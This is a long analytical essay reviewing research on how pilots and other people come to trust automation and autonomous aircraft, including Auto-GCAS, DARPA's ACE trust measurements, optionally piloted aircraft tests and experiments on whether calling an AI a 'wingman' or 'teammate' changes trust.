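Each aviator did four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable. They filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation before the trials, and one about their trust in this particular automation after each trial. The computer recorded how long they kept the automation on and whether they turned it on themselves or when prompted.

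Scores on the two trust questionnaires were positively correlated, though the correlation was barely statistically significant (p = .047). Neither score predicted how often the aviators turned the automation on, how often they followed its prompts or how long they left it on (all p > .48).

How often the aviators handed over a job without a prompt depended heavily on the job. With 17 aviators and four trials, there were 68 chances to hand over each one. The aviators handed over resource management in 59 (87%) and tracking in 51 (75%), but communications in only 25 (37%) and system monitoring in 24 (35%). They tended to hand over jobs that needed continuous adjustment and keep those that involved listening and watching for something to go wrong. If flight leads did the same, they would readily leave formation-keeping to a drone and keep the lookout for themselves, whatever they had said about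 trusting it.

Aviators who followed a prompt also rated their workload higher on average than those who did not (20.8 against 15.9). Busy people seem to accept help because they need it, which fits Hobbs and Li's warning that heavy reliance need not mean strong trust. The pilots most likely to accept a CCA's suggestion may therefore be the ones with the least attention to spare for checking it.

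Using the automation improved scores by about one point for each 10% increase in use, but it did not make the work feel easier. Ranes and colleagues suggested that the aviators kept monitoring the automation while it did the job. The Air Force pilots with the lagging drone also reported that supervising a machine took effort.

The aviators also used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. This may have been sensible rather than poorly calibrated, even though one version made three times as many errors as the other. If doing the job by hand became the better choice only above 30% errors, both versions were worth using. Ranes and colleagues offered a similar explanation, that aviators may have found both "good enough" when they had four jobs to do.

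The finding that trust did not predict use needs the same caution as the Air Force laboratory's finding that one bad drone did not spoil the others, because both are failures to find an effect in a small group. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real but moderate link between trust and use. Scores on Scielzo and Lin's questionnaire correlated at 0.48 with following recommendations, and the tornado experiment found a modest link between CONS ratings and behaviour. The results may differ partly because participants answered different questions at different times. Hartzler and colleagues argued that questionnaires mostly record beliefs about whether a machine deserves trust, while behaviour also depends on the risk at the moment of choosing. A rating of one recommendation, given seconds before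 deciding whether to accept it, should predict the choice better than a general opinion given after the trial.

A survey that gave one aircraft several names could test whether the word "wingman" changes how much pilots say they trust it, but pilots may not use a drone the way their stated trust suggests. Researchers would also have to record which drone a pilot sends, what the pilot looks at and when the pilot takes a task back.

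The participants in these simulators were in no physical danger, which is one reason some researchers have taken their measurements in aircraft.

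## Trust measured in flight

Pilots were letting software take over a fighter in an emergency long before anyone flew a CCA. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) pulls the jet up before it hits the ground, then gives control back once the danger has passed. Pilots can switch it off, so it works only if they trust it enough to leave it on. Its test pilots had flown it at real terrain, so they could judge it in a way that simulator subjects could not.

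### How Auto-GCAS won over its test pilots

Auto-GCAS is designed to prevent accidents in which a working aircraft flies into the ground because its pilot is disoriented or has blacked out under high acceleration. Earlier systems mostly gave warnings. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that warnings were not enough because an unconscious pilot cannot respond, a disoriented one may respond wrongly, and false alarms wear down trust. Auto-GCAS therefore flies the recovery itself. Its designers ranked avoiding the collision third among its priorities, after doing no harm to the pilot or aircraft and not impeding the mission.

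The difficulty was deciding when Auto-GCAS should take over. Engineers had previously used height above the ground, which is a poor guide because a jet sinking at 100 feet per second takes five seconds to lose 500 feet, while one diving at 600 feet per second takes less than one. The Auto-GCAS team used time instead. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they felt they had to, and then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The engineers used these flights to find the moment after which pilots no longer considered a recovery premature. The nuisance budget is the time between that moment and the last one at which the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground.

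The software acts when only 1.5 seconds remain, according to Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 G, five times the force of gravity. Two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the danger grows and meet when the system takes over.

Lyons and colleagues found that avoiding needless takeovers mattered more to the test pilots' trust than any other factor they identified. A hypothetical example may show why. Suppose a pilot flies 2,000 hours in a career, a real danger of crashing arises once every 10,000 hours, and the system takes over needlessly once every 100. The pilot should expect 20 needless takeovers and will probably never experience a useful one. Removing the needless takeovers would therefore change that pilot's experience of the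 system far more than making it better at preventing crashes.

A CCA that reported failed plans would face the same problem if plans seldom failed. But the nuisance budget was possible because pilots could fly at a hillside and show engineers when a pull-up came too early, and nobody can identify the moment a plan fails as precisely.

Both papers draw on questionnaires and interviews with 15 experimental test pilots, apparently the same ones. Besides the lack of false alarms, the pilots valued the system's reliability (its designers expected it to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident seen in the past), the chevrons, and a recovery like the one they had learned in training, which Auto-GCAS began slightly later than they would have.

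Pilots still had reasons to resist Auto-GCAS. They learn to rely on themselves, and the software takes control of the aircraft from them. Koltai and colleagues found that some people in the Air Force believed that crashing into the ground "weeds out the weak" and that a good pilot would not need the system. Several test pilots thought it would help their colleagues but did not mention that they might benefit too. There were also rumours that the system did not work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed carried it. Some pilots believed they had flown Auto-GCAS when they had flown something else with a similar name.

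Most of the test pilots strongly agreed that they had good working relationships with the engineers and managers, and some said this made them trust Auto-GCAS before they had flown it. The test pilots were also more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it. Pilots who fly with CCAs may find this kind of trust harder to develop, because the software could come from any of several companies and they might never meet the people who wrote it.

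Koltai and colleagues then asked the pilots to plot their trust in the system against its capability, at the beginning and end of their experience with it. A diagonal line on the graph showed where trust matched capability exactly. The 11 pilots who completed the graph generally started below the line, trusting the system too little, and ended close to it but still slightly below. This is the most direct evidence from a real aircraft that pilots can learn to trust autonomy about the right amount.

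The graph is weaker evidence than it looks because the pilots supplied both numbers, their trust in the system and the capability they thought it had. A pilode who greatly overrated Auto-GCAS and trusted it accordingly would have landed exactly on the line. The pilots were also recalling their first impressions, and Koltai and colleagues warn that people who had helped develop the system may have viewed it too favorably.

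Three of the 15 pilots said that Auto-GCAS would change how pilots fly, and one admitted that he had been more comfortable flying lower because of it. The chevrons might encourage this by showing pilots exactly how close they can get, so a display that helps pilots understand a machine could also lead them to rely on the machine for something its designers never intended. Test pilots who develop systems typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who test systems for operational use typically wanted them on.

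Auto-GCAS is in some ways a poor model for a wingman. It does one thing, in a situation that physics defines clearly, and it rarely acts. The test pilots' acceptance of it shows that they will hand over control in an emergency, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would let software choose how to fight.

### Who watches the autopilot in a dogfight

DARPA took up that harder case in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which used dogfights, or close combat between aircraft within sight of each other, to increase pilots' trust in autonomy. Breaking Defense (2024) linked ACE directly to the Air Force's plans for CCAs, because pilots would have little use for an autonomous partner they could not trust to fly safely.

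The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, which flies modified L-29 jet trainers, made the trust measurements. According to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA’s Air Combat Evolution Program Prepares for Phase 2 Subscale Live Flights*, the first phase of ACE included L-29 flights to measure a pilot's trust in AI. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, who earned his doctorate at Iowa, said in Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat* that when the software is on and the fight begins, the pilot is "putting his or her life in the hands of an AI algorithm".

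*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports what seems to be the main study from this work. The Air Force Test Pilot School paid for the study and supplied its nine pilots. The study used nine short combat scenarios in live flight. In each, an autonomous agent controlled the pilot's own aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot, acting as mission manager, monitored the agent and did other tasks.

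The method depended on giving the pilots a second job. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a briefing by the Air Force colonel who had managed ACE for DARPA, summarizes the method as dividing the pilot's attention and tracking where the pilot looks. A pilot with nothing else to do may watch the autonomy constantly even if it is excellent. When there is other work to do, each look at the autonomy takes time away from that work, so the pilot's choices reveal more about how much watching the pilot thinks the autonomy needs.

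Highland and colleagues used three indicators:

- whether pilots disengaged the autonomy,
- their "cross-check" ratio, a measure of how they divided their visual attention between checking the autonomy and their other work, and
- their mental workload, estimated continuously during the flight.

The researchers validated the indicators against conventional questionnaires and called the result the first real-time measure of objective trust indicators in operationally relevant live flight. Their study mainly shows that signs of trust can be tracked during the hard maneuvers of a dogfight. Nine pilots are too few to establish how much fighter pilots in general would trust such software.

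The paper's most important caveat is that researchers still have to sort the measured trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. Suppose a pilot checks the autonomy every 10 seconds, and a dangerous manoeuvre leaves six seconds to correct it. If the error is equally likely to begin at any point between checks, the pilot will notice it in time in 60% of cases. With 1.5 seconds, as when Auto-GCAS takes over, the figure falls to 15%. The eye tracker would record the same behaviour in both cases, although checking that often might be sensible at high altitude and reckless near the ground.

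Separating the cases requires knowing how good the software is, and how good the pilot is. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation from the software company SoarTech, set out a rule from earlier research by Okamura and Yamada. Let *P*auto be the probability that the machine succeeds at a task, *P*man the probability that the person would succeed by hand, and *P*trust the person's estimate of *P*auto. Then:

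- overtrust means *P*trust > *P*man > *P*auto, and
- undertrust means *P*trust < *P*man < *P*auto.

A pilot might win 60% of a certain kind of dogfight and believe that the software would win 80%. If the software really wins only 50%, the pilot overtrusts it by this rule. If it wins 70%, the pilot still overestimates it, but letting it fight is the right decision. The rule ignores mistaken beliefs that don't lead to the wrong decision, as in the earlier check-or-skip example.

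Highland's three indicators are at best evidence about *P*trust. The other two probabilities are hard to measure in a dogfight because they change from second to second, and *P*man also depends on how much attention the pilot can give to flying. A pilot who would win 60% of fights with nothing else to do might win far fewer while also managing a mission. Trusting weaker software would then be reasonable.

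### What calibration did in the cockpit

Taylor's company was designing displays to correct a pilot's trust during the fight. One showed whether the software rated its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. Another gave its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. A third warned of coming manoeuvres, so that a sharp turn wouldn't surprise the pilot. The company built the displays in virtual reality. Pilots liked the first, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was in trouble. The chance of winning was hard to compute, and the manoeuvre warning was not fully working when pilots tried it.

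Taylor pointed out that calibrating trust sometimes requires telling the pilot to trust the software less, which may be awkward for the company selling it. The displays also depended on information from the autonomy's suppliers, whose software did not all produce the same data. The software revised its assessment several times a second, so the displays had to show the changes slowly enough for a person to follow.

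In a later Iowa study, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a different aid in flight, a system intended to help pilots divide their attention well. Pilots did combat tasks other than flying during live air combat manoeuvres, with and without the system. The researchers measured where the pilots looked, how they moved their heads, their workload, their task performance and their trust. With the system on, task performance and trust rose and workload fell.

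The aircraft and manoeuvres were real, but the autonomous agents were, in Smith and Schnell's words, "simulated to be in control". This is a sensible way to study pilots before the software is ready. But if the pilots knew the agents' control was simulated, some of the trust they reported may have been trust in whoever or whatever was really flying. DARPA partly funded the study through ACE.

The rise in trust is also not necessarily an improvement. An attention aid that made pilots comfortable enough to stop watching bad software would produce the same three results, at least until the software did something dangerous. To be better calibrated, pilots would have to trust good agents more and poor agents less, or at least keep catching the poor agents' mistakes. Better performance on the other tasks is not enough to show this, because a pilot who ignores the autonomy has more time for them.

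The study may draw on flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California that Kohler (2024) described in *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner*. During a 30-day visit, two L-29s supported "Have Fortitude", a project that aimed to develop trust in autonomy for ACE. Major Kyle Smith, an experimental test pilot who was then a doctoral student at Iowa, took part.

In a related Iowa thesis, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) examined which phases of air combat raise or lower a pilot's workload while an autonomous pilot controls the aircraft. The factors studied included the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions, as well as the number of tasks in the cockpit and the information on its displays. The public abstract mentions results without giving them and does not specify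 whether the manoeuvres were flown or simulated, so it is better evidence of what researchers thought worth measuring than of how pilots behaved.

Those factors matter for any aid that directs the pilot's attention. If closing on an enemy raises the pilot's workload even when the software does the flying, the pilot will probably be least able to check the software when it is most likely to make a fatal mistake. A display that gave the same prompts throughout the fight would then take up too much of the pilot's attention in one phase and too little in another.

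### Counting the times a pilot takes over

Disengagements look like the most straightforward sign of distrust. Makers of self-driving cars count the miles a car covers between them, and Javorsek wanted air forces to count hours per disengagement. He argued that the car industry builds performance and trust together by releasing modest driver aids first and keeping a person ready to take over. Auto-GCAS and Death Claw followed the same path. Death Claw automated the last part of aiming a gun, and pilots praised it unanimously after flight tests in 2017. By contrast, the Air Force was trying to move almost directly to full autonomy with one special test aircraft and very few flight hours.

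That aircraft was the X-62A, a modified F-16. ACE's algorithms first flew it in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), two months after Highland and colleagues published their study. In later ACE dogfights, the software flew it against human-piloted F-16s, according to Aerospace America.

Even a perfect record in such fights would prove little. If pilots never had to take over in 20 independent dogfights, the true rate could still be about one takeover in seven fights at the usual 95% confidence level (0.86²⁰ is about 5%). To show that the software fails less than once in 1,000 flight hours, testers would need roughly 3,000 hours without a failure. Javorsek cited an estimate that proving a self-driving car as trustworthy as a human driver would take 275 million miles, and asked how many hours the Air Force had. He suggested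 converting whole squadrons of crewed fighters into test aircraft to get enough hours.

Even that many hours would be hard to add up if the software kept changing. Breaking Defense reported that the ACE team sometimes altered the X-62A's flight control software within a day. Such quick changes help fix faults, but hours flown on one version are only partial evidence about the next. A pilot who leaves the AI in control may also be trusting the engineers and the safety limits around it, much as the Auto-GCAS pilots trusted the people who built that system.

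Counting takeovers also assumes that pilots take over because they distrust the machine. A Canadian test campaign shows that they have other reasons.

### Three years in a small Canadian aeroplane

The Canadian company Ribbit fitted its autonomy software to a Challenger 2, a light two-seat aeroplane that can fly with or without a pilot on board. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews some 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023, in summer and winter and in strong crosswinds. Two test pilots and three engineers watched synchronised cockpit video and flight data from their own flights. They rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the software and how much trust they had needed to let it continue. Someone took over when the trust needed exceeded the trust they had.

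This threshold explains much of what the crews did. During taxiing the threshold was low because the stakes were, but pilots sometimes took over anyway, impatient with software that accelerated and braked too gently. In a count of disengagements, these takeovers would look like distrust. During take-off the threshold rose with speed, vibration and the amount the crew had to monitor, and the pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch. If the nose dropped suddenly just after lift-off, the pilot's stress rose and trust fell, even when the movement was perfectly safe. The threshold was highest on landing.

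The earlier check-or-skip calculation predicts this pattern. There, a missed error was 20 times as bad as a check, so skipping the check made sense only if the software was at least 95% reliable. If a missed error is 100 times as bad during landing, skipping makes sense only at 99% or above. A pilot who thinks throughout that the software is 97% reliable would leave it alone at first and watch it closely on landing.

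In level flight the software always gave a more comfortable ride than the test pilot and kept more precisely to the flight path. The crews' trust rose slowly as they watched, then settled at a higher level. Familiarity with ordinary autopilots probably helped, though it may also have raised their expectations. But when engineers measured stability by having the aircraft rock back and forth increasingly quickly, pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying it themselves, even though they knew the software had finer control. Wang and colleagues suggest that a sense of being in control and the physical stress of the motion mattered more.

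The study's trust curves cover individual test sequences, not the full three years. The crews also reconstructed their ratings afterwards, partly from their own body language and the times they disengaged the software. Trust may therefore appear to fall before a takeover only because the crew already knew, when they made the ratings, that a takeover followed. Most of the authors worked for Ribbit, which withheld some technical details, and the flights were not designed as a trust experiment. Still, the study's detail about particular moments is useful, and the rise in trust during uneventful flight fits what the Auto-GCAS pilots reported.

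### When the drone is another aircraft

In most of these flights, the pilot sat inside the aircraft that the software controlled or appeared to control. If the software flew that aircraft into the ground, the pilot would die. If a CCA crashed, the Air Force would lose an aircraft it may already have accepted losing, so pilots might reasonably let a CCA try things they would never allow in their own jet. But some of a CCA's mistakes, such as failing to detect an attacker, could also kill the pilot, without any warning the pilot could feel.

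The Canadian crews reacted to acceleration, vibration and the nose dropping at the wrong moment. A pilot commanding a CCA has none of these cues. Their absence would sometimes help, because harmless movements could not alarm the pilot, but it would also hide real signs of trouble. Ribbit's aircraft could also fly under remote supervision from the ground, but Wang and colleagues did not compare the crews' trust on board with their trust from the ground station, which would have been informative.

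The measures would have to change as well. A CCA pilot cannot disengage the software and take the stick. The nearest equivalent is to cancel or change an order, which a pilot may do because the battle has changed, even if the drone has done nothing wrong. Eye tracking would also be harder to interpret. In a dogfight, a pilot can check what the autopilot is doing by looking at the instruments or the opponent, but a pilot who looks at a CCA's symbol on a tactical display may be checking the drone or may just want to know what its sensors have found.

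Researchers have begun flight tests in which people in crewed aircraft command stand-ins for drone wingmen. The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* describes tests in which a person in an L-39 jet ordered two AI-driven L-29s to attack simulated enemy fighters. In May 2026 the Operator Performance Laboratory (2026) published Lockheed Martin's summary of a flight in which a crewed "quarterback" aircraft commanded two surrogate CCAs from a tablet. Lockheed Martin said autonomy like this can cut pilots' workload, but gave no workload figures or trust ratings.

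An aircraft described as "AI-driven" in these accounts may still have a human pilot at the controls. In another Lockheed Martin test with the Iowa laboratory, a simulated jamming mission, experienced pilots flew the L-29s by following headings, altitudes and speeds set by the AI, according to DefenseMirror's *Lockheed Martin and University of Iowa Demonstrate AI-Enabled Uncrewed Aircraft*. This tests the software's decisions at little risk, but a commander who knows a trained pilot will refuse a dangerous instruction has less reason to check the AI closely.

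None of these accounts includes measurements of how much the commanding pilots trusted the other aircraft. There also appear to be no public data on pilot trust from flights with actual CCAs, though the Air Force may well have collected some without releasing them.

The Iowa methods could supply such data fairly easily. Researchers could track the eyes of the commander in the L-39, give the commander a second task, and have one of the L-29s occasionally carry out an order badly in a way agreed beforehand with its safety pilot. Because the researchers would know when each error began, they could record how long the commander took to notice it, and whether the commander then watched only that aircraft more closely or both.

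## Whether the word itself changes trust

These simulator and flight studies varied how reliable the machine was, when it failed and what the pilot could see of it, but not whether it was called a wingman. Yet the word's critics and defenders disagree most directly about its effect on pilots. Critics fear that it makes pilots check the drone too little, while defenders think it makes clear who leads and what to demand. Both sides assume that the word affects pilots, and if it doesn't, their disagreement is mostly about taste.

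Experiments with other kinds of AI offer some evidence, provided we separate presentation (what an organisation calls the machine) from perception (what the person working with it takes it to be). An air force can easily change the presentation, but it has much less control over perception. A pilot may hear "wingman" in every briefing and still think of the drone as a rack of missiles.

### Teammates in name and in conviction

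In *What's in a Name?*, published online in *Human Factors* in June, Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson (2026) tested this difference in three studies. They expected a label to work through mind perception, or how much of a mind people think something has. They divided this into agency, such as the ability to plan and set goals, and conscious experience, such as the ability to feel. To measure acceptance, they asked how useful the AI was, how easy it was to work with and, in the two studies that were experiments, whether people intended to use it. They also measured cognitive trust, which is judging the AI dependable, and affective trust, which is feeling that it cares.

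The first study concerned perception only. The researchers asked 751 American employees who used AI at least weekly to think of one AI at work and rate how far they saw it as a tool, a support and a teammate. People who saw it more as a teammate credited it with more agency and conscious experience and accepted it more. The study doesn't show that seeing a machine as a teammate makes people accept it, since an employee may come to regard an AI as a teammate because it has been right for a year, much as a flight lead does with a lieutenant.

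In the second study, 485 undergraduates read a scenario in which a newcomer, either a human or an AI, joined their team as a "teammate" or as a "support". Students rated the AI teammate's agency at an average of 4.68 out of 7 and the AI support's at 4.35, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .062). Their ratings of the AI's conscious experience hardly differed between the two labels. When the newcomer was human, the label made no significant difference to either rating. Harris-Watson and colleagues think people are less sure what an AI can do than what a human can, so a label can affect their first impression of an AI more. If they are right, the word "wingman" should most affect the pilots who know least about the aircraft.

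The third study, of 505 undergraduates, compared the labels "teammate" and "tool" for a newcomer that was always an AI. "Teammate" raised ratings of the AI's agency and conscious experience. Students who saw more agency in the AI also accepted it more, so the label indirectly raised acceptance. But once the researchers controlled for how much of a mind students perceived in the AI, the label lowered all three measures of acceptance.

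| Measure of acceptance | Effect of "teammate" through agency | Remaining effect of "teammate" |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 |
| Intention to use | +0.13 | −0.35 |

These figures are points on the rating scale. For usefulness they add up to −0.17, excluding any effect through conscious experience. Because the two routes have opposite effects, the label had no significant overall correlation with two of the three measures. Calling a drone a wingman might likewise lead a pilot to think it has more judgement but like it less. Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that "teammate" may make people feel threatened or worried about their jobs, though they did not measure this. Fighter pilots have more reason to worry about their jobs than most students do.

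The negative figures need some caution because the researchers could randomly assign the labels but not the students' opinions of the AI's mind. Controlling for those opinions means comparing students who saw equal agency in a "tool" and in a "teammate", and the two groups may differ in other ways. The negative effect also did not appear consistently across the three studies.

The effects on trust were small. The word "teammate" raised cognitive trust by 0.15 points through perceived agency, and affective trust by 0.13 points through perceived conscious experience. A shift of that size might never change what a pilot does, because a belief about a drone matters only when it crosses the point at which checking the drone becomes worthwhile. The students also could not be right or wrong about the AI, because it existed only in a paragraph of text. These studies measured acceptance, which is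 good or bad depending on whether the machine is trustworthy.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, found a similar result with short videos about chatbots. People who watched a video presenting chatbots as companions attributed more mental capacities to them. The effects on reliance, tested in a follow-up with 604 people, were less clear-cut. "Companion" is closer in meaning to "loyal wingman" than "tool" is, so these results give some support to the critics' fear about beliefs and weaker support to their fear about behaviour.

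### Labels that fail to take

Some labels do not even change beliefs. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine a day's work in recruitment or science with the help of an AI, described as either a tool or a teammate. After exclusions, about 150 people had read one of these versions. On a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), readers of the teammate version rated the AI 30.6 on average, and readers of the tool version rated it 27.7. That difference was not significant, and neither were the differences on two separate questionnaires about each role. Most people seem to have pictured a tool whichever version they read.

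The researchers then set the assigned labels aside and compared people by how they had perceived the AI. The more someone saw it as a teammate, the more trust they reported (a correlation of 0.60) and the more team cohesion, a feeling of belonging together (0.80). The second correlation may be partly due to overlap between the questions, since anyone who agrees that "The AI and I together form a social unit" will probably also agree that they have a good relationship with it. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory because its hypotheses differ from those they had preregistered.

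The 0.60 describes people who came up with the idea of a teammate themselves, so it doesn't show that the word "wingman" breeds trust. The word the researchers chose made no detectable difference. Similarly, a survey of CCA pilots after a year of flying might find that those who think of the drone as a wingman trust it most, but that wouldn't show that the word caused their trust. They might think of it that way because it has performed well, in which case their trust would be well placed.

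Behaviour can be even harder to change. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had groups of four play ten rounds of a game for real money. In each round, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. A player got back only 0.375 of each token they put in, so each player did best by keeping everything, even though the group did best if everyone gave. The fourth player was always a simple program, which was labelled as human for 114 of the 236 participants and as AI for the other 122.

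Labelling the fourth player "human" or "AI" made no significant difference to how much people gave, and a further test ruled out any effect larger than 5 tokens in 100. People mostly followed what the group had given in the round before and what they had given themselves. This offers some support for the idea that pilots will judge a drone by what it does, but the players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the fourth player had contributed. Mutzner and colleagues suspect that a label might matter again where people can trace each action to its source, as a pilot watching four drones usually can. The study also compared "human" with "AI", which is a different contrast from "wingman" and "aircraft".

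In *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?*, 46 all-human teams completed a simulated task, and the researchers led some teams to believe that one or more teammates were autonomous agents. In interviews afterwards, those teams described their teamwork differently. This is compatible with the result of the token game, because believing that a partner is a machine can change how people describe working with it without changing how much they contribute. That is another reason to measure what pilots do as well as what they say.

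### When the words describe a different machine

Only one of the available experiments on framing concerned a weapon, and it varied what the system could do as well as what it was called. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Twente, Biester (2025) described a military AI to young adults either as a decision-support tool that made recommendations to a human commander or as an autonomous decision-maker that engaged a target by itself. The participants trusted the decision-support tool significantly more. People who are more wary of a machine that can fire on its own are responding to what it can do, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of labels alone.

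Biester's study is relevant because people disagree about what "wingman" covers. General Kunkel used "loyal wingman" to mean an aircraft carrying extra missiles that he could fire, while other people picture one that uses its own judgement. If the word makes a pilot imagine the second kind, the pilot might trust the aircraft less, which is the opposite of what the critics predict. Biester also found that people who knew more about the military trusted the system more, but knowing more about AI made no such difference.

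The most relevant sample so far is the 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who took part in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The cadets had seven or ten seconds per picture to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. A teammate then offered an opinion, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still going through it.

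Cadets changed their answers at nearly the same rate for the AI (6.5%) as for the human (6.1%), but almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser (8.5%) as for one still in testing (4.6%). In a comparison group of 702 civilians of similar age and education, neither distinction made a significant difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets respond more to evidence about a system than to what kind of adviser it is.

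However, the researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the one still in training. The cadets were responding to another description. That was sensible, since in real life testing is some evidence of reliability. But it suggests that a contractor's assurance that its software has passed extensive tests could change what pilots do more than the word "wingman" does, and that assurance would deserve at least as much scrutiny.

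### One word, several kinds of team

Specialists have not settled whether people should think of AI as a tool or as a teammate. *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, debates the question. The evidence does not settle it, partly because researchers use the word "team" for quite different arrangements.

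In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers on human-AI teaming in full to find out who was working with whom. Based on titles and abstracts, 74 had looked like core evidence on the subject, but only 38 of those still did after that reading. In 27 papers, one person worked with one AI, yet 14 of these described their results in terms such as teamwork or collaboration. So did 20 of the 23 papers about groups of people working with an AI.

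Their clearest example compares two medical papers. In one, specialists examined videos of lesions with and without an AI's advice. In the other, doctors and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive care teams alongside an AI agent. Both count as human-AI teaming, but only the second can show whether an AI helps people speak up to each other. A lone pilot with four drones is more like the specialist than the intensive care team. A formation that also includes human wingmen and takes orders from an air battle manager resembles both, and findings about the lone pilot may not hold for this formation, or vice versa.

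The same problem affects the experiments on labels. The students in *What's in a Name?* imagined an AI joining a team that already included other people. Hoffmann and colleagues' readers imagined an AI that helped them with their own work, and Mutzner and colleagues' players shared a pot with two other humans. These different arrangements may explain why one label shifts opinions and another does not, and counting the studies for and against would hide this.

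Shi and colleagues also found that only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see what the AI produced. This matters for aircrew because a pilot might check a drone less if the battle manager is watching the same data. The sample was deliberately varied, so the counts do not show how common these faults are across the field. The keyword rule used to sort outcomes also could not distinguish papers that measured teamwork from those that only mentioned it.

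### What students can tell us about pilots

Most participants in these studies were students or members of the public who read a description, so they are poor substitutes for fighter pilots.

The first is experience, since pilots will come to judge a drone from hours of flying with it rather than from a paragraph of description. Harris-Watson and colleagues acknowledge that a label may have its largest effect when people judge an AI from a short description. They cite earlier research in which people's reactions became better calibrated with repeated use. On this reasoning, the word "wingman" would matter at the start of training and less and less after that.

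Pilots also know much more about what the word means. To a student, "teammate" suggests a friendly helper, while to a flight lead, "wingman" is a job with duties, and the lead has had to correct how wingmen perform some of them in debriefings. This knowledge could strengthen the word's effect, because pilots attach expectations to it, including the habit of taking silence as a sign that all is well. It could also weaken the effect, because a pilot knows exactly which of those duties the drone has never performed. The studies of civilians don't help decide between these possibilities.

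Finally, skilled people need advice less. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain why their cadets changed their answers about half as often as the civilians. But the cadets were also better at the task from the start. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians managed 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is usually right should change their mind less often, whatever their training has taught them about AI. AI was also far more familiar by 2025, when the cadets took part, than in 2022, when the civilians did.

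The label experiments on civilians are still useful because they had hundreds of participants, so they could detect small effects that a simulator study with 13 pilots would miss. They show that a role name can, at least sometimes, modestly change how much agency people see in a machine. They don't show whether pilots react the same way, or whether the effect would last through a few flights.

### The experiment nobody has run

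Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment comparing pilots' trust in the same aircraft when it is called a "wingman" and when it is called something else. The closest is a simulator study described by PsyPost. Type names such as "SNAKE" and "LION" had no detectable effect on fighter pilots' trust in that study, but neither name suggests anything about the aircraft's judgement.

The missing experiment would not be hard to design. The simulated drones and their errors would be the same for everyone, but one group would hear "your loyal wingmen" throughout and the other "your uncrewed aircraft". Each pilot should hear only one version, since a pilot who heard both would guess the purpose. After the briefing, each pilot would estimate how reliable the drone was at each duty. The failure of Hoffmann and colleagues' descriptions shows why researchers need to check whether the wording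 affected pilots' expectations. The main analysis would still have to compare pilots by the briefing they received, because grouping them by what they perceived would lose the benefit of random assignment.

Suppose the drone gets 10 of every 100 actions wrong. Some errors should be visible, such as flying towards the wrong target. In others, the drone should carry on without sending a message after the plan has failed. The clearest prediction of the critics' theory is that pilots who treat the drone's silence as they would a human wingman's should miss more of these silent errors.

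The researchers would record how often pilots checked the drone's sensor data before accepting an action, and how often they overrode the drone. They would need to count overrides of errors and overrides of good actions separately, because two groups with the same total could trust the drone differently. Each group could override 15 actions, with one stopping eight errors and seven good actions, and the other stopping three errors and 12 good actions. The second group would be trusting the drone more when it is wrong and less when it is right.

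Sample size is the main obstacle. Imagine that pilots check half of the drone's actions on average, and that individual pilots differ from this with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points between the two words, the researchers would need, for each word, about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/10)² ≈ 63 pilots.

An experiment that split 13 pilots between two words could reliably detect only a difference of about 31 points or more. To make a finding of no effect informative, the researchers could choose a difference too small to matter and test whether the true one is smaller, as Mutzner and colleagues did with a limit of 5 tokens. A limit of 10 points would require about 69 pilots for each word, or 138 in all. That is nearly twice as many as answered the largest survey of fighter pilots on trust in wingmen, but a simulator is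 much cheaper than an aircraft, and several air forces could share the work.

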